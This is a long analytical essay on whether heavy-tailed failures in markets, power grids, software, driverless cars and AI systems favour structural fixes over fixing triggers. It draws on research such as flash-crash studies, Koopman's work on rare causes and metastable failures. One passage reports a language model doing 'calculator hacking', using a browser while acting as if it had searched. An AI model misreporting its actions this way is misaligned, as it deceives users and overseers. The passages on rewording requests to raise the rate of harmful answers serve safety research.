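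Later work allowed the outside rate to vary. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (2019), Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette strongly rejected a σ of 1 for the markets they studied. The same researchers examined the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (2020) and found that σ was usually well below 1 and depended little on the length of the window. Assuming a constant outside rate had little effect on the estimate of σ over two hours but could raise it by as much as 0.3 over several days.

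The dispute has continued in 2026 with new reasons for doubt on both sides:

- Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found that about half the recorded price changes in some heavily traded American stocks come from how the data feed combines quotes from different exchanges. A one-cent rise often appears as two half-cent rises less than a millisecond apart, and the model treats the second as a reaction to the first. The raw data imply about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data do.
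- Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a system with σ = 0.65 that had a short burst at 1.35. A fit that assumed a constant σ typically gave 0.96, and in 86% of the simulations it couldn't rule out 1.
- *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows that if influence fades slowly, a finite record reveals how a system behaves over the times it covers far better than it reveals σ, which also counts influence that arrives much later.

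Both camps find that most price changes result from earlier ones, at least in recent E-mini data. They have not settled whether σ is 0.8 or 1. The average cascade size is five changes at 0.8 but infinite at 1. An estimate near 1 is weak evidence of a critical market, since several ordinary fitting problems also produce it. Estimating σ for AI failures from their timing alone would run into the same problems. Logs that record which output each agent read would be better, because researchers could use them to trace directly which error led to which.

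Bouchaud suggests that competition among market makers might keep a market close to its critical point. These firms offer both to buy and to sell, and profit from the gap between the two prices. Competition narrows the gap until they barely break even. When prices start to swing, they risk heavy losses, so they widen the gap or withdraw, which makes prices swing more. The competitive pressure on them resembles the pressure on AI companies to cut human checks. But Bouchaud adds that nobody has confirmed this market mechanism, or any of its rivals, with clear predictions that could have failed.

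### Crashes above the power law

Sornette argues that some of the largest events have causes of their own and are not just small events that kept growing. These "dragon kings", as he calls them, are larger than the distribution of the other events would predict. He believes their causes can make them partly predictable.

Sornette's main financial evidence uses drawdowns, which are unbroken runs of losses. Suppose a market falls 10% in a day about once in 1,000 trading days. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in a billion trading days, or every four million years. Crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades, so large losses evidently make further losses more likely. He reports that a single curve fits about 99% of drawdowns, and that a test rejects, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the few largest follow the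 same curve. Two thirds of these outliers were crashes that followed a bubble.

That curve, however, has a tail only slightly heavier than an exponential, so events too large for it might still fit a power law. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) provides a better test, using futures prices at 30-second intervals. It reports power-law tails with outliers, or dragon kings, beyond them. But the result depends on what counts as one event. Sornette sees no dragon kings in the daily returns of the Dow Jones, where even the crashes of 1929 and 1987 are consistent with an α of 3. Dragon kings appear only when he joins consecutive losses into one event.

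One plausible mechanism comes from Bouchaud's version of the sandpile, in which the slope sometimes passes the critical point before anything slips, and the whole pile then collapses. These system-wide avalanches add a bump to the end of the power law. Sornette expects such bumps where the parts of a system are strongly connected and very similar. He cites an experiment on rats given a drug that provokes seizures. Seizure energies followed a power law in nine rats on low doses, while 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses had an extra group of large seizures. Thousands of trading programs built on one AI model would also be very similar, but this is only an analogy.

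The claim about prediction is weaker. Sornette looks for a price that rises faster than exponentially, with swings that get closer together as the crash approaches. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports that his group gave advance warnings of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. A list of successes doesn't show how often the method gives false alarms. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, an early critique, points out that there were very few crashes to test the method on and no convincing theory behind it. It also discloses that such an analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for May 1995, which did not happen.

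Another critic, Feigenbaum, found that the evidence for the pattern before the 1987 crash disappeared when he left out the final year of data. Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, answered that he had removed the part where the signal is strongest. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a signal that is strongest in the final year leaves less time for a warning. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* complains that Sornette and Johansen kept details of their method secret, so nobody else could reproduce the results.

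### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm a large investor, which TraderPlanet names as Waddell & Reed Financial, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

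High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. American regulators concluded that high trading volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

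At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, one firm placed only sell orders from 2:32 until 2:51, so the selling continued for more than five minutes after the pause. The pause probably worked by giving other traders time to return. This is a clear example of a structural fix containing a failure while its trigger was still active.

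MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes two separate crises during the 2010 flash crash, one in E-mini futures and one in individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically as prices fell, and some shares were left with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to end the day down 348.

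A trigger-level fix might also have helped, since a price limit in the selling program would have slowed its sales as the market fell. But people still disagree about what triggered the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which a limit on the selling program would not have prevented.

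Filimonov and Sornette compared the crash with 27 April 2010, when a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a fall of similar size with similar trading volume. σ stayed normal that day, but on 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, which would lengthen the average cascade from about 4 price changes to 20. The two falls therefore seem to have had different mechanisms, which their sizes alone would not have shown.

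They also suggest that σ could give early warning, because at 2:30 pm it was already above a level that only 5% of estimates exceed. But they made a new estimate every five minutes, so about four a day would exceed that level in ordinary trading.

### What trading halts do

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and later tightened the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but nobody can observe what prices would have done without them, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March.

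A trading halt can also make a fall worse before the halt takes effect. As the market nears the threshold, traders who fear that they won't be able to sell later have more reason to sell now. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the market took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, then reached 7% within a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

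Bad news could also have sped up the selling, so these two days don't prove that the rule caused it. But the design made a rush to sell more likely, because after the first halt the market had to fall only two more percentage points to close for the day. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart, and the first two stop trading only briefly.

Halting one part of a connected market can also let related prices drift apart. On 24 August 2015, trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times, across 471 shares and funds. Many of these were funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do this safely while either was suspended. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. A limit that stopped some AI agents while others kept acting on their output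 could cause similar trouble.

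## When failures have many rare causes

The evidence from grids, software and markets is mostly about the size of failures. A separate claim is that most failures come from a great many causes, each rare. People often confuse the two claims because they call both a "heavy tail" or "long tail".

Failures can have heavy-tailed losses without having many rare causes, and they can have many rare causes without heavy-tailed losses. The CrowdStrike crash was enormous, but it came from one faulty file. A fleet of delivery robots might instead have 1,000 minor bumps a year for 900 different reasons, with no bump costing much more than another. Fixing failures one at a time would work badly for the robots, even though their losses have no heavy tail. It could work well for a company whose largest losses all come from the same few bugs. Whether trigger-level fixes work therefore depends more directly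 on the number of causes than on the sizes of failures, and AI incident records can't show whether those sizes are heavy-tailed.

### Koopman's surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see.

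Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developers will see each kind about ten times in the test. Their chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so they will almost certainly find all 100.

Suppose instead that there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once every 100 billion miles. The car still meets a surprise every million miles, and the test still produces about 1,000 of them, but almost every one is new. The developers see only 1% of the kinds. After they fix those, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

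Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate a possibility. His next slide, which describes the real world, has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

### Estimating the causes nobody has seen

Developers can find out which of the two situations they are in, because the same surprises keep recurring in the first test and hardly ever recur in the second. Suppose cause i produces failures at a rate rᵢ per mile. The chance that T miles of testing miss it is e^(−rᵢT). If the developers fix every cause they have seen, and every fix works, the expected failure rate that remains is

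R = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT).

Nobody knows the rates of the unseen causes, but the test log still gives an estimate of R. The chance that cause i turns up exactly once is rᵢT · e^(−rᵢT), so the expected number of causes that turn up exactly once is T times R. If N₁ is the number that did so, then

R ≈ N₁/T.

In Koopman's second case, about 990 kinds turn up exactly once in a billion miles. The estimate is therefore 0.99 surprises per million miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. The developers can calculate it without knowing that 99,000 other kinds exist.

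The statistician I. J. Good published this kind of estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to make it fail. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's inputs are a poor guide to what users will encounter. They instead use the share of pre-release testers' reports that describe a defect nobody else reported.

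On average, this share overestimates the risk from unseen defects, but a single estimate can be too low, so it is not the conservative upper bound they call it. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate from 25 reports was below the true value in 47% of samples. A developer who wants a real upper bound has to add a margin to the estimate.

They also argue that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, since no more users can reach a hidden defect than reach the one blocking it. This holds only if the blocking defect is also unseen. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of users, and all of them report it. The crash isn't counted among the defects seen once, but fixing it lets those users reach pages they have never tested.

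Real causes differ in how rare they are, whereas those in Koopman's example are all equally rare. Suppose the number of causes with a rate above r is proportional to r^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1. As the amount of testing T grows and the causes it reveals are fixed, the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to T^(κ−1). Halving that rate takes four times as much testing at κ = 0.5 and 32 times as much at κ = 0.8. Fixes keep reducing the failure rate, but each further halving takes far more testing than the last.

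### Whether retraining repairs whole classes

Retraining a model can change how it handles every similar input, whereas a patch to ordinary software usually removes one bug. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data left out rain and construction zones. More pictures of people in yellow might have fixed the problem for both road workers and children in raincoats. Koopman had already conceded in his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that generalising to classes of unusual situations would help.

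How much it helps depends on the size of the classes. Suppose that retraining the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise on one kind also fixes all the others in its class.

| Kinds repaired by each fix | Miles between surprises after a billion test miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.11 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 22 billion |

If each class contains 1,000 causes, the developers have 100 classes to find, as in the first case, but classes of ten would leave them with 10,000 to find, which is almost no improvement.

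Koopman gives two reasons to expect less from retraining. One is that many failures come from new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A model could learn to recognise pedestrians, poles and stop signs well and still confuse these two scenes, and there are far more combinations than objects.

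Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix even the failure that prompted it. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* story about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end training, in which one model learns the whole driving task, because it is hard to work out which new data will remove an unwanted behaviour, though he calls this speculation.

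His definition of an edge case makes part of his argument hard to test. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that any mistake made without an equipment defect is by definition caused by one. It follows that edge cases cause nearly all the mistakes, but not that there are many different edge cases.

The number of rare situations depends on how finely we divide situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates the share of a model's inputs in use that fall into situations with fewer than five training examples. The estimate was about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. But the sensor figure comes from splitting activities very finely by tilt and intensity of movement, and the share rises with every split. A model may also do well in a situation that was rare in its training data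 if it was trained on similar ones.

For the choice between fixes, two failures have the same cause if one fix repairs both. A company could measure how often failures share a cause by retraining on half of the failures it has seen only once and checking how many of the other half disappear. If most do, many failures share each cause, and N₁/T greatly overstates the remaining risk.

### What the driverless-car data show

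No driverless-car company appears to have published such a test, but crash rates give some indirect evidence. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study by IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Rare causes evidently haven't kept Waymo's cars from crashing much less often than people on the roads where they operate.

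It is less clear whether Waymo is still getting safer by fixing the problems it finds. After 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers had in the same conditions, and 92% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The reduction in crashes with any injury was still 82% after 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and after 270 million, while the reduction in crashes with a serious or fatal injury rose to 94% and then 95%.

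The figure for all injuries hasn't changed. The totals are cumulative, but the latest 100 million miles make up more than a third of the distance, so a large improvement would have been visible. We would expect a constant rate in Koopman's second case, but also if most of the remaining crashes were other drivers' fault, since Waymo counts crashes regardless of blame, or if new cities brought new difficulties. The June update included Atlanta for the first time. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that in the IIHS study the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin a small sample showed Waymo doing slightly worse than people.

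The improvement in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo estimated that, at over 4 million miles a week, it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. That implies its vehicles had been in roughly three serious-injury crashes after 170 million miles and still roughly three after 270 million. At the earlier rate, the additional 100 million miles would have produced about two more, with about a one-in-seven chance of none.

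Fatal crashes are even rarer. In the talk, Koopman assumed one critical accident per 100 million miles and recommended testing for three to ten times that distance, or 300 million to 1 billion miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the lower figure. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, which removes many possible surprises.

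Crash rates also miss some of the failures that worry Koopman. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake doesn't appear in the figures. He accepts that nobody can catch every edge case, and asks whether companies can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks they are at least a decade away from doing so, if it is possible at all.

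Koopman thinks companies have already stopped relying on training alone. When a robotaxi is unsure, it asks a remote human assistant for help, so the crash figures measure the car and the assistants together. An assistant can deal with a surprise that no developer foresaw, so this remedy depends much less on how many causes there are. But the car has to recognise that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. The cars also share the assistants. In a power outage, many cars may ask for help at once, and a problem that one assistant could have solved in a minute may block streets across a city.

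### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on 1,000 questions and then release it to people who ask billions. If the test produces no failures, N₁ is zero and so is the estimate of the remaining risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn from safe answers.

A model's answers vary at random, so a question that got a safe answer may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, p, for each question and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If ψ is the score that one question in n exceeds, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

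ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the riskiest 1% of test questions have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000, that factor is two thirds. The forecast p is then about 0.2% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

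They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

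The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the tests also measured only the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, because checking every possible harmful answer takes far more computation.

The method can handle many rare triggers because it doesn't require a list of them. But developers must name the bad behaviour in advance, which they can't do for Koopman's surprises. The questions users ask must also resemble those in the test, and they don't when people adapt their attacks to the model.

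Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, later found a way to measure the chances with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They also found that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording one request raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

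That sensitivity makes it harder to block dangerous requests one by one. Angell and colleagues nevertheless report accurate forecasts of the worst risk among unseen requests. Their test was fairly easy, because they split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the measured and unseen sets, so almost every unseen request was a rewording of one they had already measured.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the size of failures by estimating the chance that an answer exceeds a given length or degree of repetition. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, move step by step towards those that produce more extreme answers, and multiply the chances of passing each step. If a tenth of prompts pass each of three steps, the final chance is one in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 answers and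 no access to the model's inner workings. However, they warn that their artificial prompts don't show how often real users would see such answers.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, they had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation differed from the real service.

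Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they studied. This suggests that the common kinds are few enough to fix individually. It is weak evidence about the rare ones, because for GPT-5.4 they set the threshold for detecting a new kind at about 0.003% of conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a service with a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 of them.

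## Whether a heavy tail favours structural fixes

The step from heavy tails to structural fixes needs four premises:

1. The sizes of failures are heavy-tailed.
2. The system, and not the trigger, determines how large a failure becomes.
3. The triggers are too many to remove, or the triggers of large failures look too much like those of small ones.
4. A structural fix is affordable, and people won't undo it by adapting to it.

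The evidence so far mostly concerns the first premise. Even if that premise were certain, a company couldn't use it alone to choose a fix.

### What a heavy tail implies by itself

The expected yearly loss is the number of failures times their mean size. Preventing half of the triggers, without regard to how large the failures would have been, therefore halves the expected loss. This is true of any distribution with a finite mean, however heavy its tail.

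If a company has 100 failures a year whose sizes follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.2, the mean size is α/(α − 1) = 6 and the expected annual loss is 600. The company could prevent half of its failures, cap every loss at 100, or make the tail lighter by raising α to 1.5. If damage grows by 10% an hour until someone stops it, as in the earlier example, raising the chance of catching it from 12% to 15% an hour would raise α from 1.2 to 1.5.

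| Change | Expected yearly loss | Failures above 1,000 per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0.025 | 22% |
| Half as many failures | 300 | 0.013 | 12% |
| No loss above 100 | 401 | 0 | 0 |
| α raised to 1.5 | 300 | 0.003 | 3% |

Halving the triggers saves as much as raising α, and more than the limit. A company that can absorb any loss should choose whichever is cheaper. If a loss of 1,000 would bankrupt the company, it has good reason to prefer the limit or the higher α, but that reason depends on its finances as well as on the tail.

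The value of the limit depends heavily on α. A limit of C removes this share of the expected loss:

(m/C)^(α−1) / α.

With m = 1 and C = 100, the limit saves 7% of the expected loss at α = 1.5, 33% at α = 1.2 and 76% at α = 1.05. It saves more than halving the triggers only if α is below about 1.125. An estimate of α near 1.2 from 100 incidents has a standard error of 0.12, so a company would rarely know whether its α was above or below 1.125.

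A high limit is worth considering only when the tail is heavy. If failure sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same mean of 6, only about one failure in 17 million would exceed 100, and the limit would save almost nothing.

### When the mean is infinite

Comparing expected losses doesn't work when α is 1 or below, and such values are not rare in the study of disasters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of α of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, about 0.65 for detected fraud in companies, and 1 or below for the worst cost overruns in IT projects. For banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had estimates below 1, but only two significantly so.

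Real losses have a ceiling, so their true mean is finite, but the estimate of that mean depends largely on the ceiling assumed. At α = 0.8, raising the ceiling from a million to a billion times the smallest loss makes the mean about four times as large. Chen and Wang warn that using such bounds to avoid an infinite mean can give varying or misleading results.

When α is below 1, preventing triggers reduces losses in an ordinary year more than proportionally. The typical yearly total grows as n^(1/α), where n is the number of failures, because the largest loss dominates it. At α = 0.7, halving the number of failures divides the median yearly loss by about 2.7. But losses above any fixed large size become only half as frequent.

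One common structural fix does worse. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, compared keeping all of one's exposure to a single loss with spreading it over several independent losses from the same power law. When α is 1 or below, spreading raises the chance of exceeding every level above the minimum. With exposure divided equally among k systems, there are k times as many chances of a loss, and each loss is 1/k as large. For large losses, the chance of exceeding a given size changes by a factor of about

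k^(1−α).

At α = 0.5, moving from one system to two raises the chance of a loss above 100 from 10% to 14%. At α = 1.2, the same move makes very large losses about 13% rarer, and at α = 3 it makes them 75% rarer. Diversification therefore helps less as the tail gets heavier. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later proofs for losses that don't all follow the same distribution.

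Chen and colleagues prove that the theorem's result can't hold if the mean loss is finite, as it is for a bank with a fixed number of accounts. Splitting the accounts between two unrelated models makes a total loss much less likely, but it may make medium-sized losses more common, because either model can cause one. The bank should split its accounts if it mainly fears losing everything.

### Whether the system determines the size

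The best evidence for the second premise comes from large computer services. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, and can then serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Answers then arrive so late that the programs waiting for them time out and resend their requests, which keeps the database overloaded even after the operator fixes the original fault.

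Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named failures that outlast their triggers in this way "metastable". They treat the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), quotes this passage with approval in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* and agrees that companies that fix only the trigger will have similar failures from slightly different causes.

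Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. The triggers varied widely. About 45% were engineers' errors, such as faulty updates, and about 35% of incidents involved a surge in requests. In more than half of the incidents, repeated requests kept the failure going. A power cut, a network change and a software bug all led to hours of disruption in this way.

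This supports the premise for a particular kind of failure, but the search was for failures that outlast their triggers, so it couldn't have found counterexamples. The loop also doesn't determine the size of a failure by itself. Among the outages sustained by repeated requests, the shortest lasted about ten minutes and the longest three days.

Huang and colleagues' own experiments also weaken the premise. They found that whether a service collapses depends on how close it is to its limit and on the trigger's size and duration. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, and every unanswered request is sent once more. Below 50 requests a second, the service recovers from any temporary overload, because even the doubled load fits. At 80, it may survive a two-second fault but collapse after a two-minute one. Removing the trigger quickly would then prevent a large failure, even though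 the service has a structural weakness.

People who study incidents may underestimate how much the system contributes, because triggers are easier to see. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair online services, includes metastable failures in which a hidden limit in the infrastructure keeps the service slow even after the trigger is fixed. The agents reliably found the trigger but almost never the limit, which produced no visible symptom, and none worked out how the two interacted. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds and blamed a network fault that didn't exist. The benchmark's designers built these failures, so the result doesn't show how common they are, but a record of causes compiled by such agents would overrepresent triggers.

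Earthquakes are a purer example of the same idea. Eos' *All Earthquakes Are Created Equal* reports evidence that the initial rupture can't be used to predict an earthquake's magnitude, because the stress the rupture meets along its path affects how far it goes. An AI failure can differ, because in the simulated network of agents described earlier, how far a post spread depended on its content.

Even if the trigger doesn't predict a failure's final size, the early growth may. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) followed separate cascades of shares that began with the same photo. Their sizes varied widely, but a small initial part of each was enough to predict well which would become the largest. This favours detecting and containing failures over removing triggers or rebuilding the system. Containment works only if detection is faster than the spread, a condition that *The Unfolding and Control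 of Network Cascades* (2017) also sets for any control of this kind.

### Whether the triggers are too many or too alike

If the third premise means only that nobody can remove every trigger, it is probably true but not very important, because removing half of them would still halve the expected loss. The effort needed to find triggers matters more, and it rises steeply when failures have many rare causes. It also matters whether anyone can tell which triggers lead to large failures.

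Identifying those triggers would be valuable. In the example with α = 1.2, failures above 100 happen about 0.4 times a year and cause 40% of the expected loss. Their average size is 600, so preventing one avoids as much loss, on average, as preventing 100 failures of average size. If large failures have their own triggers, as Sornette argues "dragon kings" in markets do, fixing those triggers could be the easiest way to remove most of the harm.

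*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives the best evidence that this can happen. The researchers studied 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. In 48 of the failures, which they called catastrophic, all or most users lost service or data. They traced each of these 48 from the first fault to the result.

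The starting events were varied and often complicated. About 77% of all 198 failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed them. But in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. In 35% of the catastrophic failures the mistake was trivial, such as error-handling code that was empty, contained a programmer's note to finish it later, or shut down the whole cluster of computers over a minor problem. In another 23%, any test that ran the code would have exposed the mistake.

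The researchers then wrote a program that searches for the trivial mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these. The researchers estimated that the program would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures.

If similar tests prevented 58% of the failures above 100 in the worked example, they would stop only about one failure every four years. But they would cut the expected loss by 23% without any company having to redesign anything.

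The 58% deserves some caution because it comes from 48 failures, and the researchers already knew each bug when they judged whether a test would have caught it. They took the failures from databases of software bugs, which leave out most configuration mistakes. They also defined "catastrophic" by the share of one system's users affected, so the study doesn't show how much money the failures cost or whether the same mistakes cause the largest outages.

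The study also makes the distinction between the two kinds of fix look less useful. When an error handler shuts down a cluster, the trigger is an earlier fault elsewhere. Repairing the handler limits how far any such fault can spread, so it is a structural fix by the definition used here. Yet programmers find and repair these handlers one at a time, as they would any other bug.

Structural weaknesses may themselves be numerous. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces metastable failures to faults in a system's structure and sets out a method for proving that a design tolerates them. But it predicts that this work will resemble security research, in which new adversaries keep exposing new vulnerabilities. If so, a company that shifts its attention from triggers to structure will still face causes it hasn't seen.

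### Whether a structural fix is affordable and lasts

A structural fix can be expensive. In the example of the database with a cache, the operator would need ten times as much database capacity to survive losing the cache at full load. Huang and colleagues say that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient. Charapko (2024), one of the researchers who first described these failures, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that staying out of the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

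Some structural fixes are much cheaper. For the example service that can handle 100 requests a second, limiting repeated requests to 10% of the number of normal requests would raise the safe load from 50 to about 91 requests a second. Structural fixes include both this limit and a tenfold increase in hardware, so a single cost for the whole category means little.

Companies also need to know what their safeguards already do. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper by Amazon engineers, reports that ordinary protections, such as health checks and spreading requests across machines, prevent or reduce the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The case for spending more on structural fixes rests on the rare failures that get past these protections.

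A fix can also lose its effect over time. Brooker describes how this happens without anyone deciding to take more risk. A team that checks its error rate every week may allow more repeated requests, because they hide small faults and lower the rate. The same change can turn a short outage into a storm of repeated requests. Bronson and colleagues similarly argue that efficiency improvements that help only in normal conditions lead operators to run the system further beyond the load at which it would recover by itself.

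How much this matters depends on what people do with the new safety margin. Suppose the company that raised α to 1.5 responds by deploying twice as many agents and has 200 failures a year. Its expected loss returns to 600, but failures above 1,000 occur 0.006 times a year, a quarter of the original rate. If the company instead relaxes the controls that raised α, it loses both the lower expected loss and the lower rate of large failures.

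Self-organised criticality is an extreme case of fading, and it threatens both kinds of fix. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, studied a sandpile on a network in which each node has three neighbours. Each toppling moves three grains, and each moving grain disappears with probability ε. In the long run as many grains must leave as arrive, so

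3ε · (average number of topplings per added grain) = 1.

At ε = 0.05, each grain causes an average of 6.7 topplings, counting the grains that cause none. The researchers then imagined a controller who chooses how often a new grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade. The average cascade has about 6.7 topplings if 99% of grains start one, and about 133 if only 5% do. Preventing triggers leaves the total number of topplings unchanged but makes the tail heavier, for the same reason that rarer lightning leads to larger fires and preventing small blackouts can lead to larger ones.

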